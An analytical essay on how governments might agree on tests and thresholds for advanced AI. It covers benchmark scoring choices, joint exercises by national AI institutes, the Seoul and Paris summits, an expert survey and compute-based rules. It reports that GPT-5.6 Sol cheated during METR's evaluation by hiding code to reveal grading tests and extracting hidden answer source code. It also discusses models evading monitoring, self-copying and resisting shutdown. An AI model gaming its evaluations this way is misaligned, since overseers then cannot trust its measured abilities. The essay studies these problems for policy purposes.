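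The human baseline is just as open to choice. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and, for each level of a game, took the median number of actions among the players who completed it, so people who failed a level don't count towards its baseline. ARC Prize notes that humans can solve 100% of the games, while OpenAI estimates from the game logs that the average tester would have scored 48%. Sol's 38.3% looks close to human performance only when compared with the 48%. OpenAI has reason to prefer that lower figure while a high ranking is good publicity. If a law restricted models that outperformed humans, developers would probably argue for comparison with experts, and cautious governments for comparison with ordinary people.

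### Did GPT-5.6 Sol cross a 24-hour threshold?

Even when everyone uses the same tasks and the same harness, the scoring rule can decide the result. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's "50% time horizon", the length of software task that the model completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same kind of harness. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests used to grade it, and in another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

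Suppose A and B had agreed to restrict any model with a time horizon above 24 hours. METR's results show how that agreement would have fared.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimate | 95% confidence interval | Against a 24-hour threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Estimate below, interval on both sides |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Estimate above, interval on both sides |
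| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range where METR trusts its tasks | Estimate above |

METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement of what the model could do, so A and B would have lacked a reliable answer even if both had trusted METR completely.

B, as the developer's home government, would want to count cheating as failure. It could argue, with good reason, that a model that steals the answer hasn't shown it can do the task. A could reply that a model able to break into its own test has shown a skill that matters a great deal for cybersecurity, so it would be odd for this to lower its measured ability. A's argument is stronger if the threshold is meant to limit cyberattacks, and B's is stronger if it is meant to limit how much ordinary software work a model can automate. Both preferences are inferences. METR's usual rule came before this case, so the choice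 of rule wasn't an attempt to help or hurt OpenAI.

Besides agreeing on a scoring rule, A and B would need to decide how to handle uncertainty. Under METR's usual rule, Sol's interval runs from 5 to 40 hours. Sol is over the threshold if A restricts a model whenever the upper end exceeds 24 hours, but well under it if B requires the lower end to exceed 24. METR adds that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so whoever writes the instructions can also change the result.

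The scoring rule also affects competition between companies. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the usual rule puts Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. Counting Sol's cheating as success would presumably put it ahead of both.

METR instead used benchmark scores that OpenAI shared, along with the long-term trend in AI, to judge that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks and could not fully automate AI research. Such expert judgement is sensible when a test fails, but it is harder to write into an agreement between governments that don't trust each other, especially when some of the evidence comes from the developer.

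METR's work also shows why a tester's access matters. OpenAI gave METR the finished model, a "railfree" version and the model's unedited reasoning, or raw chain of thought. In return, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement and OpenAI reviewed the report before publication. METR understood the review as a check for confidential information and changed none of its conclusions as a result. But it acknowledged that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on non-public information, and it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. METR also argued that testers would need deep access to a company's internal systems to find out whether a model has learned to evade monitoring.

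OpenAI required a review, and METR sees a need for deeper access in some cases, so both sides' preferences about access are partly on record. Governments would probably divide similarly, with a developer's home country worrying about foreign testers learning trade secrets and other countries worrying about what they weren't allowed to see.

### Adopting a protocol and applying it honestly

Suppose A and B agree on all of these choices. B may readily accept A's strict protocol because it can adopt the protocol in public and apply it badly in private. Before a score has consequences, B gains little by doing this and loses some of the benefit of comparable results. But once the two governments agree to restrict models that complete more than 50 of the 100 tasks, a false low score could be worth a lot of money.

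B's developer doesn't need to invent any numbers. Suppose its model would complete 53 tasks on average, and each test uses a fresh sample of tasks, so scores again have a standard error of about five. A single honest test then has about a 31% chance of giving a score of 50 or less. If the developer runs five tests and reports only the lowest, the chance that it can report 50 or less rises to

$$1-(1-0.31)^5\approx0.84$$

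Every reported score would be genuine. Only the four missing scores would make the report misleading.

Weak elicitation is even harder to prove. If a tester gets a model to complete 40 tasks, the model can do at least those 40, but it might do more with a better method. An outsider may not be able to tell whether a tester who missed that method was dishonest or just unlucky. An agreement could reduce this problem by accepting the highest valid score from any approved tester. Outsiders can sometimes get far more out of a model than the standard test does. Claude Opus 5 at first scored only 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, but TNW reports that it completed all the levels in a harness that Nvidia made. Outside testers would still need access to the model, and a developer trying to hide a high score would have good reason to refuse it.

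Penalties could also remove the financial incentive to file false reports. If withholding a model would cost a developer $500 million and auditors catch one false report in ten, the fine must reach $5 billion before the expected penalty equals what the developer gains by reporting falsely. If auditors catch half of them, $1 billion is enough. Kasirzadeh argues that the company framework she examined lacked ways to hold a developer responsible for false negatives, where an assessment wrongly puts a dangerous model in a safer category. She also warns that companies could argue for a looser definition of catastrophe, such as a higher death threshold, so that their systems fall into a lower risk level.

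Present-day reporting gives some idea of how companies behave when scores matter, although for now their incentive is to score high. OpenAI announced that Astra had scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. A widely repeated comparison set that figure beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the plain harness. TNW, which had printed the comparison, later explained that the like-for-like figures were 62.7% and 7.8%. The improvement was still enormous, but the misleading comparison exaggerated it.

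TNW also relays a finding by the magazine Fortune that OpenAI changed five figures in its launch post after publication. Astra's reported hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back. Some of the changes favoured Anthropic's models. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy use the word "benchmaxxing" for rerunning evaluations under different conditions until the number improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI gave Fortune the more innocent explanation that the model version, harness and grading are often still changing in the last hours before a launch. He suggested that companies state what changed whenever they revise a published figure. The episode doesn't prove bad faith, but if careful observers can't agree on why the figures changed when only publicity was at stake, A would find it very hard to show that B had cheated on a test worth half a billion dollars.

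### Is it easier to agree before a threshold exists?

One might reply that all of this applies only to measures that already have consequences. If governments agree on the protocol before anyone attaches a threshold to it, they have little to fight over and no reason to cheat.

The arithmetic of holding out supports the reply. Suppose that without a threshold, A's favourite protocol is worth 3.1 to A and B's favourite is worth 2.9, while a mismatch still gives 1. Over ten years, A gains by holding out for $k$ years only if

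$$k+3.1(10-k)>29$$

which requires $k$ to be less than about 0.95. A would therefore give up within a year, where it was previously willing to wait more than six.

Urpelainen's study of OECD talks on chemical regulation also offers some historical support. The United States and Europe agreed to accept each other's test data, but not each other's procedures for companies to notify regulators of new chemicals. This looks like a case where a measure was easier to agree on than a duty, though Urpelainen attributes the difference to how entrenched each side's domestic rules had become. If he is right, governments should settle AI protocols early, while their own testing systems are still new, and the lack of a threshold is a separate advantage.

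The reply is weaker if governments expect a threshold. Suppose A expects the small stakes to last for three years, after which a threshold will make the payoffs 4 and 2 for the remaining seven. Accepting Y now would give A $3\times2.9+7\times2=22.7$. Holding out for $k$ years and then getting X would give it $40-3k$ if $k$ is at least three. A would therefore do better by holding out for up to about 5.8 years than by accepting Y now, even though the protocol has no legal consequences when the talks begin.

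Governments have reason to look ahead in this way because, as Büthe and Mattli explain, World Trade Organization rules require members to use international standards whenever possible as the technical basis for laws that affect market access. If an AI protocol became an international standard, it could gain legal force in many countries without another negotiation over its contents. Some governments already treat standard-setting as a contest. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the US government aims to use its position in standard-setting bodies to promote approaches that reflect American values and to counter authoritarian influence.

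Developers have a stake in the choice of measure even before a threshold exists. OpenAI objected to the plain ARC-AGI-3 harness when the benchmark affected only its reputation. But this pressure may help, because a developer that wants high scores will look for the best harness and publicize it, which is what a cautious government would want from elicitation. OpenAI advertised a score of 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark, in its launch post. It would have much less reason to publish its methods if a score of 100% meant that it couldn't sell the model. Governments that want strong elicitation in a protocol may therefore get more help from developers now than after they attach a threshold to it.

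## What have governments agreed about measuring advanced AI?

Ten governments have been working on common methods for testing AI without setting a threshold for acceptable risk. In November 2024, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which links their public AI testing bodies. The members have since renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety", which suggests that their priorities had changed.

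The Network has published three joint testing exercises, a list of points its members agree on, and a guide to good practice. Governments had pledged at a 2024 summit in Seoul to work on thresholds, but the guide doesn't set any.

### Three joint tests

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Subject** | Maths, reading and general knowledge | Harmful requests in ten languages | Agents: fraud, data leaks and hacking |
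| **Models** | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Unnamed |
| **Who ran them** | US, UK, Singapore | Singapore, with partial repeats by Australia and Japan | Singapore, France and South Korea (fraud and leaks); UK, EU and Australia (hacking) |

The 2024 pilot shows that competent testers can easily get different scores from the same model. In one part, the American, British and Singaporean institutes gave Llama a set of school maths problems. All three showed it eight worked examples and had it reason step by step, and the Americans and Singaporeans used the same eight examples. According to Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), the US measured 96.4%, the UK 94.8% and Singapore 89.9%. When the testers compared their code and transcripts, they found differences in how their software picked out the model's answers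 and in how much text it let the model write. Singapore then corrected its score to 96.2%.

In a reading test, the institutes deliberately gave Llama different prompts. The US had the model reason step by step and spent extra time refining the instructions, and got 82.7 out of 100. Singapore gave basic instructions and four examples and got 77.5, while the UK gave basic instructions and no examples and got 73.3. Nobody had made a mistake. If a law had applied to models that scored above 80, only the American testers would have found that it covered Llama.

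In the 2025 exercise on languages, human and automated marks differed on some answers. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts, covering crime, privacy, copyright and attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules. Human markers found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable on average, and 73.7% of the other's. The institutes also had a third model mark the answers, since automated marking is much cheaper. Its marks differed from the humans' on 18.9% of answers in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu, and on more than 5% in six of the ten languages.

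Many of these disagreements concerned answers that began with a warning but then gave harmful help. In one prompt, the user asked whether they could run a DNA test on a named man's lock of hair. The automated marker accepted the answer because it was factual and contained a warning, but the human marker rejected it because its tone and detail seemed to encourage the test.

Canada's testers found that some prompts meant to catch models helping with illegal acts involved acts that are legal in Canada. For instance, copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* expired there at the start of 2016. Better marking would not solve this problem, because two countries could agree on the wording of a prompt and the method of marking and still need to count different answers as correct.

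The July 2025 exercise tested agents, which are AI systems that take actions such as reading files and sending messages. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026) reports that two models were given 156 tasks in each of nine languages and behaved safely in about 46% and 23% of them on average. The automated markers did worse than in the earlier exercise. Depending on the language, one differed from the human markers in 15% to 36% of cases and the other in 23% to 41%. The humans also disagreed with each other on some tasks, such as whether an agent may send someone's personal data to a doctor without removing the name. Measuring safety therefore involved a value judgement, as the National Research Council found with toxicology.

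In the hacking part of the exercise, testers gave two models ten attempts at each task. On a set of 79 tasks, one model had both successes and failures on 45, and the other on 39. The choice between one attempt and ten, which divided governments A and B in the hypothetical case, would have affected about half of these tasks.

Faults in the tests may also have lowered the scores. The instructions for one task gave the wrong file name, which caused four of the ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of problems with the test machines in 40% of one model's failed attempts and 13% of the other's, although Seah and colleagues think more capable models would probably have worked around these problems. Their report also contradicts itself about the effect of raising the "temperature", a setting that makes a model's output more random. In the main analysis, a higher temperature hurt Model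 E and not Model F, but the summary of findings reverses the two.

These exercises were meant to expose such problems. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) describes the agent exercise's main aim as improving test methods, not ranking models. Singapore lost nothing by publishing its mistaken 89.9% next to the corrected figure, but its government would have had a reason to defend the lower score if a higher one had barred a Singaporean company's model from the market.

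Singapore and South Korea have since gone further in a joint study, *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026). Their institutes agreed on the scoring criteria and the main features of the software around the model, then built their test environments separately to see whether that changed the findings. A and B would need similar checks before either could safely rely on the other's results.

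### Who writes the tests and who runs them

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) describes what each member did, based on the published reports. In every exercise, the institutes in charge also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya marked and analysed answers in Kiswahili in the 2025 language exercise, and it wrote ten new tasks on fraud for the agent exercise. But Singapore ran those tasks, and Kenya's testers used Singapore's scoring framework.

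Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running a model in any of the three exercises. They found none for Canada either, so poverty can't be the whole explanation. The reports don't show whether either country wanted a bigger role. A member that hasn't run the models has to take the scores on trust. The automated markers in the agent exercise were also least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya could benefit from this arrangement and still gain less than Singapore does, as Krasner expected of cooperation among unequal states.

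### Eight points of agreement and five open questions

Members met in San Diego in December 2025 and published what they had agreed in February 2026. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points. Evaluators should:

- start with a clear objective
- publish enough for others to repeat the test
- fit the test conditions to the purpose
- check the quality of their results
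- report each evaluation separately
- make the main findings readable for non-specialists
- make results robust, for instance by estimating uncertainty
- consider different languages and cultures

Few competent testers would object to any of these. On elicitation, where the pilot had produced a gap of more than nine points, the members agreed that evaluators may measure either a model's best performance or its performance in ordinary use, depending on the objective. That would allow both the American and British ways of running the reading test.

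The members left five questions open. The most important for thresholds is whether evaluations should use "risk models", which are theories of how the thing measured could lead to real-world harm. For A and B's cyber test, a risk model might be that an AI able to complete 60 tasks could break into old hospital software, that a certain number of criminals would try, and that some would succeed. UK AISI notes that, at their best, risk models tie evaluations to concrete scenarios. People at the meeting pointed out that some evaluations, such as public benchmarks, do not measure risk. That is a fair reason to leave a risk model out of a school maths test, but a government that wants to restrict AI models above a certain score needs some explanation of why that score is dangerous. The members have not agreed that an evaluation should include one.

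The other four questions were what evaluators should prioritise, what information they should share, how flexible report templates should be, and how to test whole AI systems rather than models alone. By July 2026, members had published papers on three of the five questions. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists one from Singapore on testing whole systems, one from Canada on sharing information and one from France on priorities. It lists no papers on risk models or report templates.

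Canada's institute argues for as much openness as possible, but would let evaluators withhold sensitive material such as test questions on biological weapons or hacking. This is sensible, but outsiders would then find it hardest to check the tests on which a threshold would probably depend. The French paper advises evaluators with little time or money to ask first what decision their work will inform, and which results would change the next step. Anyone who writes down those results in advance has come close to setting a threshold, though under the French advice each evaluator would do this alone, for its own decision.

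### The guide of July 2026

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, around the time of a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. The guide is for third-party evaluators, particularly those new to the work. It covers tests that software can mark without a human judging each answer, mostly tests of capability.

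It builds on NIST AI 800-2, draft guidance on automated benchmarks from the US standards agency NIST. Three of its principles for designing a protocol follow that draft: results should be comparable, conditions should resemble real use as far as practical, and costs should be controlled. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says that the consensus reached in San Diego reflected many of the efforts of NIST's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Krasner would probably attribute this overlap to American power, while Büthe and Mattli could reply that the US had a draft ready early and hosted the meeting, and the record fits both explanations.

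The guide says evaluators should always score different models in the same way, but may prompt them differently to find the most that each can do. It also advises evaluators to tune their prompts on one set of tasks and report the score on another, because prompts tuned to particular tasks can give a misleadingly high score on them. As a starting point, it suggests keeping 20% to 30% of the tasks for the final score.

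Suppose A and B follow this advice and keep 25 of their 100 cyber tasks. If the model's true success rate is 60%, the standard error of the score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6\times0.4}{25}}\approx0.10$$

That is ten percentage points, twice what it was with all 100 tasks. The score would be cleaner but less precise, and A and B would have more trouble telling whether a model had really passed a threshold of 50%. The guide notes that the number of tasks matters more than the percentages, so the solution is to write more tasks, which costs money.

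Evaluators following the guide should record and justify most of the choices that could divide A and B. They may leave safeguards on or off if they document which. They should report how much reasoning they allowed and how they combined several attempts into one score. They should also try to prevent and detect cheating, but the guide has no rule on whether an attempt in which the model cheated counts as a failure. That choice greatly changed METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol.

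Strictly speaking, the members haven't agreed on a protocol. Government A could test with one attempt per task and government B with ten, and both would be following the guide as long as they reported the number of attempts. Good reporting might raise each government's payoff from mismatched protocols from 1 to, say, 1.5, because each could see why the scores differed, but matching protocols would give each of them 3.

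### What a threshold would need

The guide also leaves out several subjects, most of which A and B would have to know about before they could sensibly restrict a model.

| Left out of the guide | Why A and B would need it |
|---|---|
| Interpretation of results | To judge how much danger a score of 60 implies |
| Safeguard testing | To find out whether criminals can get round the filters that cut the score to 5 |
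| Agentic evaluations | To see whether the model can carry out a long attack with real tools |
| Studies of human uplift | To find out how much more a criminal achieves with the model than with an internet search |
| Propensity evaluations | To learn how often the model does harmful things nobody asked for |
| Expert assessment | To judge whether the model can do specialised work, such as virology, at a professional level |

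These gaps affect some kinds of threshold more than others. A red line against models that copy themselves and resist shutdown would depend on agentic tests of whether a model can do these things and propensity tests of whether it tends to. A limit on help with biological weapons would depend heavily on uplift studies and expert assessment. A multiple-choice virology test falls within the guide's scope, but a good score shows only that the model knows the answers. Governments could use such a test as a quick first filter, much as Koessler and colleagues would use training compute.

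The guide's omissions have ordinary explanations, so they are poor evidence that anyone refused to discuss dangerous capabilities. New evaluators are likely to run automated tests first, and the guide refers readers elsewhere for some of the missing subjects, including agentic tests and uplift studies. Many of its practices apply to agents anyway, and the members plan to give agents particular attention in further guidance.

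The gap in how to interpret test scores is harder to fill with more guidance on testing, because the danger a score implies also depends on each country's defences.

### Common words, common evidence and China

The narrowest kind of agreement is on the meaning of words. In 2023 the EU–US Trade and Technology Council, a forum for talks between the two, published a joint list of definitions for AI terms, and a revised edition followed in 2024. The EU went on to impose binding duties on developers through its AI Act, while the US has no equivalent federal law. These different laws were no obstacle to shared definitions, which did not require either side to change its rules, but the definitions also don't show that the two sides' views on regulation have moved closer. They are still useful because testers use basic terms differently. The Network's guide warns readers that some people use "evaluation"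 for a single set of tasks and others for the whole testing effort.

The International AI Safety Report offers a shared account of the evidence. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an opinion piece on the OECD's AI website, says that more than a hundred experts prepared the 2026 edition, with the support of over 30 countries and multilateral organisations. The report found that current tests often fail to predict how AI performs in real use, because either the results are inflated or the test conditions are unrealistic. A government can accept this finding whether it wants strict laws or none. The opinion piece says that agreement on the need for better evaluation is emerging even though the EU, China and the US regulate AI differently.

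China is the most important country outside the Network. India is also outside it, although it has its own testing institute and the joint exercises included Hindi and Telugu. NIST says the US takes part in the Network partly to "counter authoritarian influence", so it seems very unlikely that the US would welcome China as a member.

Chinese experts have nevertheless called for common measurement. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026) comes from a Chinese-led programme headed by Zeng Yi, of Renmin University and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, of the University of Cambridge. Its contributors included people from Alibaba Cloud, Huawei and Tencent. The report recommends coordinating safety evaluations so that they produce comparable evidence that others can review. For dangers that could be widespread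 and hard to reverse, it also recommends testing before deployment and setting capability thresholds in advance.

The report goes further than the Network's guide by naming thresholds. But it says it doesn't represent any country's position, and it leaves out military uses. Experts can recommend thresholds without giving up any sales or weapons, so the report is better evidence of what researchers agree on than of what Beijing would accept.

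China's absence from the Network matters less for agreeing on how to measure risk than it would for agreeing on how much risk is acceptable. The Network's guide and the test data from its language exercise are public, so a Chinese institute could use them without an invitation and compare its results with everyone else's, at no loss to the members. But China's absence would weaken a joint promise to withhold dangerous models, because a Chinese developer could sell the kind of models the others had agreed to withhold.

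### Was agreement easy because it was coordination, or because it binds nobody?

The joint exercises support the first explanation. When the three institutes got different maths scores in the pilot, they compared their code and brought the scores within two points of each other. No institute had to monitor or threaten another, since each wanted results the others could use. Members with very different laws took part, as one would expect if they were solving a coordination problem.

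The documents fit the second explanation better. Stein's definition of "self-enforcing" requires an immediate loss, but a government that ignored the eight points of consensus would mainly lose some credibility with other testers. The US sat out the agent exercise and hosted the next round of talks five months later, with no obvious harm to itself or the Network. Since a member can leave and rejoin so easily, the agreement is weak evidence about whether states keep agreements that are against their interests.

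Neither explanation accounts well for the members' failure to agree on how flexible a report template should be. Hardly anyone stands to lose money or power over a template, so this should have been an easy coordination problem. They probably disagreed because they run such varied tests that no single form suits them all. If so, even governments that want the same thing could be slow to agree on a detailed protocol for purely technical reasons.

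The two explanations therefore apply to different parts of the record. Members can agree on specific tasks, tools and scoring rules for a joint exercise when no company or government loses anything by the result. Their standing agreements mostly leave those choices to the evaluator. A and B would need a fixed protocol for measuring dangerous capabilities when the results could cost somebody a lot of money, and governments have not yet tried that combination.

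Governments test unreleased models, where the stakes are higher, under national arrangements. According to the opinion piece on the OECD's site, CAISI has voluntary testing agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI, and a US executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary framework for testing frontier models. These arrangements are between the US government and companies, so they do not oblige the US to share its findings with other countries, such as Kenya or France.

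In November 2026, Adan and colleagues found no published joint exercise after the one on agents in July 2025. The planned guidance on agents should reveal more about how much members agree on than the first guide did, because agent tests come closer to the abilities that governments fear. If the guidance sets the number of attempts, the amount of computing allowed and the treatment of cheating, members will have agreed on choices that can determine whether a model crosses a threshold. If evaluators are only asked to document those choices, A and B will still have to negotiate them.

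## What has come of the attempts to set shared thresholds?

Governments pledged in the same document to work on both thresholds and testing, but the results were very different. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the EU adopted the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity*. All ten future founders of the International Network took part. On testing, the ministers planned to share good practice and datasets and to work on guidelines together. On thresholds, they planned to identify the points at which AI would pose severe risks, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the next summit in Paris.

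Neither pledge was firm, but the testing work led to three joint exercises and a guide, while the Paris summit of February 2025 passed without a joint proposal on thresholds. This is consistent with measures being easier to agree on than thresholds, but the difference may also reflect how the work was assigned. The ministers gave the testing work to their AI safety institutes, which had people to do it, whereas for thresholds they named no responsible body and planned only to "collaborate with the private sector, civil society and academia".

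### What ministers and companies promised in Seoul

The ministers were looking for points at which risks would be severe "absent appropriate mitigations". They suggested some, such as when a model could meaningfully help terrorists make chemical or biological weapons, or could evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They didn't discuss what a country would have to do about such a model. Governments A and B could have carried out the Seoul plan in full by declaring that a model becomes dangerous at 50 cyber tasks, and still disagreed about whether to let anyone sell such a model.

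Public accounts made the pledge sound firmer than it was. MLex (2024), a regulatory news service, reported that the countries had agreed to collaborate on "establishing the thresholds" for severe risk. The UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* was closer to the text, saying that nations had signed up to developing proposals. MLex also reported that China attended the ministerial meetings but did not join the agreement.

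Companies promised more than governments did. Sixteen of them, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai, signed a separate set of voluntary commitments, reproduced unofficially in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, and to explain how it chose them. Each also agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if it couldn't keep the risks below those thresholds.

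However, each company would choose its own thresholds. Companies were asked to get input from their home governments "as appropriate" and to keep their thresholds consistent with relevant international agreements, but governments had not agreed on any AI threshold for the companies to match. A company could set a threshold so high that no model would reach it for years and still fully comply with the commitments.

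### What Paris delivered

Before the Paris summit, the Centre for Future Generations' *AI risk thresholds policy recommendations for the AI Action Summit* urged governments to agree that the world needed standard risk thresholds for advanced AI, and to start setting them at the summit. But the French hosts renamed the event the AI Action Summit, and CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* explains that "action" mostly meant getting people to adopt AI. It adds that President Emmanuel Macron wanted to convey optimism and opportunity.

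According to RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, the Paris summit's programme included no follow-up from the companies that had promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks in time for Paris. Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* concluded that the summit entirely ignored the promises on thresholds made in Seoul.

More than 50 countries, including China and India, signed the summit's closing statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but Down To Earth's *AI Action Summit* (2025) reports that the United States and the United Kingdom did not. Those two had joined the Seoul statement, but China had not. Neither statement therefore had the support of both the United States and China, the two countries whose developers matter most.

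The UK AI Security Institute and the OECD did hold an expert session on thresholds at the summit, where people from the nuclear and aviation industries met developers, civil society groups and the EU AI Office. Participants noted that developers' frameworks tended to cover similar hazards: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and AI systems acting autonomously. Agreement on which hazards to worry about is useful, but some participants warned against groupthink. Others warned against applying one standard to hazards with very different evidence, such as cybercrime, which already has victims to count, and harm from autonomous AI, which is more novel.

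Participants also found it hard to translate between thresholds set in different terms, such as a limit on risk and a limit on capability. The OECD's account ends with questions that the session left open:

- How should people measure each type of threshold, and how can they make it harder to game?
- How can AI experts and other experts work together on setting thresholds and build consensus?
- What should happen when a model crosses one?

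Nine months after Seoul, the organisers were thus still asking for help with every step from the measure to the response.

### What 166 experts wanted

Between the two summits, in September and October 2024, Schuett, Choi and colleagues asked experts what thresholds should look like for *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025). They invited 379 people and 166 responded, though many skipped questions. The experts rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

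| Statement, paraphrased | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify whether a model has crossed a threshold | 1.56 |
| If a system exceeds a risk threshold, the company should examine it further before deploying it | 1.49 |
| Governments should be able to enforce what companies must do | 1.46 |
| If a system crosses a red line, the company should pause development and deployment | 1.27 |
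| If a system exceeds a capability threshold, the company should add safeguards | 1.23 |
| Countries should set thresholds in similar ways | 1.14 |
| If adequate safeguards are impossible, the company should pause | 0.83 |
| Companies should make any breach public | 0.81 |
| Thresholds should be numerical, at least roughly | 0.62 |
| Exceeding a risk threshold should not trigger a strict rule, because risk estimates are unreliable | 0.00 |

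The support for international harmonisation is easy to overstate. The full statement was that different countries should, as much as possible, set thresholds "in similar ways". In the earlier example, A and B did that but arrived at thresholds of 45 and 80 tasks. An expert could strongly agree with the statement and be content with that outcome. Of the respondents, 32.2% neither agreed nor disagreed that thresholds should be numerical, so many of them may not have had a shared number in mind.

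The average ratings don't fit well with Schuett and colleagues' summary, which says experts agreed that companies should disclose breaches but not on how else they should respond. Pausing at a red line scored 1.27 and adding safeguards 1.23, both well above the 0.81 for making breaches public. Experts seem to have agreed on responses in general terms and disagreed about the details. They thought it was still unclear which safeguards would be adequate for which capabilities (1.13). Using capability thresholds to decide whether to pause development scored only 0.50, and ratings of that statement varied more than those of almost any other.

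The last row of the table is the most interesting for an international agreement. The experts wanted governments to be able to enforce thresholds, but on average they were neutral on whether exceeding a risk limit should automatically block a release. This is sensible within one country, where a regulator can look at each case. It would be much harder to use between A and B, since each would suspect the other of deciding every doubtful case in favour of its own developer.

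The experts also had little to lose from any of the answers. Those in the private sector, whose employers might have to comply, were less supportive. Their average rating for reporting a breached capability threshold to an independent public body was 0.5, compared with 1.33 for everyone else. They slightly opposed using training compute to select models for further scrutiny (−0.17), while the others supported it (0.79). This fits the idea that costs drive disagreement. But the private-sector averages that Schuett and colleagues report are all multiples of one-twelfth, so the comparison may include as few as a dozen people from companies.

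The survey has other limits. The US, the UK and France accounted for 61% of the respondents who gave a location. Nobody asked the experts whether thresholds were a good idea, so the survey may have encouraged them to assume they were.

The statement that experts rejected most firmly was that AI companies alone should set thresholds (−1.43). They preferred panels that included governments, companies, researchers and affected people (1.08). This contrasts oddly with what governments and companies went on to do.

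### One unit, several numbers

Lawmakers have not waited for an international agreement. Their rules differ in what they measure, where they draw the line and what follows.

| Rule | What it measures | Where the line is | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Training compute | $10^{25}$ operations | The EU presumes systemic risk, and the provider must evaluate the model and reduce its risks |
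| EU Code of Practice | Risk, in tiers that each signatory defines | Wherever the signatory puts it | The signatory must keep risk at a level it has defined as acceptable |
| US executive order of 2023, since rescinded | Training compute | $10^{26}$ operations | The developer had to report to the government |
| California's SB-53 | Training compute, then possible harm | $10^{26}$ operations; more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | A large developer must publish a framework for handling such risks |
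| New York's RAISE Act | Possible harm | The same harm as in California | The developer must mitigate the risk |

Training compute is about the closest thing AI regulation has to a neutral unit, because two governments that count a model's operations correctly should get the same result. Yet the European Union's threshold is a tenth of California's. A model trained with $3\times10^{25}$ operations would count as a systemic risk under the European rules but fall below the Californian threshold. Counting operations in the same way doesn't settle which models deserve extra attention.

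The EU's compute threshold also faces pressure to change from within Europe. An analysis on the EU Artificial Intelligence Act website recommends that the Commission update the threshold, give providers a quick way to contest the presumption of systemic risk, and explore thresholds based on capability. These changes might improve the European rule but make it harder for other countries to copy, because a capability threshold, unlike a compute threshold, needs an agreed test.

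The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, sets a common standard for assessing and reducing risk but lets signatories define for themselves how much risk is acceptable. Signatories recognise that they will often need to use at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule the risk out. But because they set their own limits, two companies could run equally good tests on equally dangerous models, and one could release its model while the other held back.

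California's law similarly defines a catastrophe but requires each large developer to describe the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model could cause one. Lawmakers have agreed on the harm to avoid, but not on how much risk of it is acceptable. Two developers' thresholds may therefore refer to the same legally defined harm even if one tolerates a 1% chance of a billion-dollar disaster and the other tolerates 0.01%.

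### Could one floor cover them all?

In July 2026, Anterola, Ball and two colleagues tried to turn the companies' different thresholds into common minimums. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) defines "harmonization" as a common minimum together with a shared procedure for measuring it. Companies could be stricter than the minimum but not looser. This requires agreement on both how to measure risk and how much risk is acceptable, which the Seoul statement had kept separate.

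Attempts to set shared thresholds start from company thresholds for cyberattacks that have little in common. OpenAI has two levels, "High" and "Critical", both defined by what a model can do. Google DeepMind has one, defined by how much harm the model would add. Anthropic has none in the February 2026 version of its framework. An earlier version listed cyberattacks as a possible serious risk without settling on a threshold, and the new one dropped the category. A model could therefore reach OpenAI's "High" level without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold, even if the two companies agreed about its abilities.

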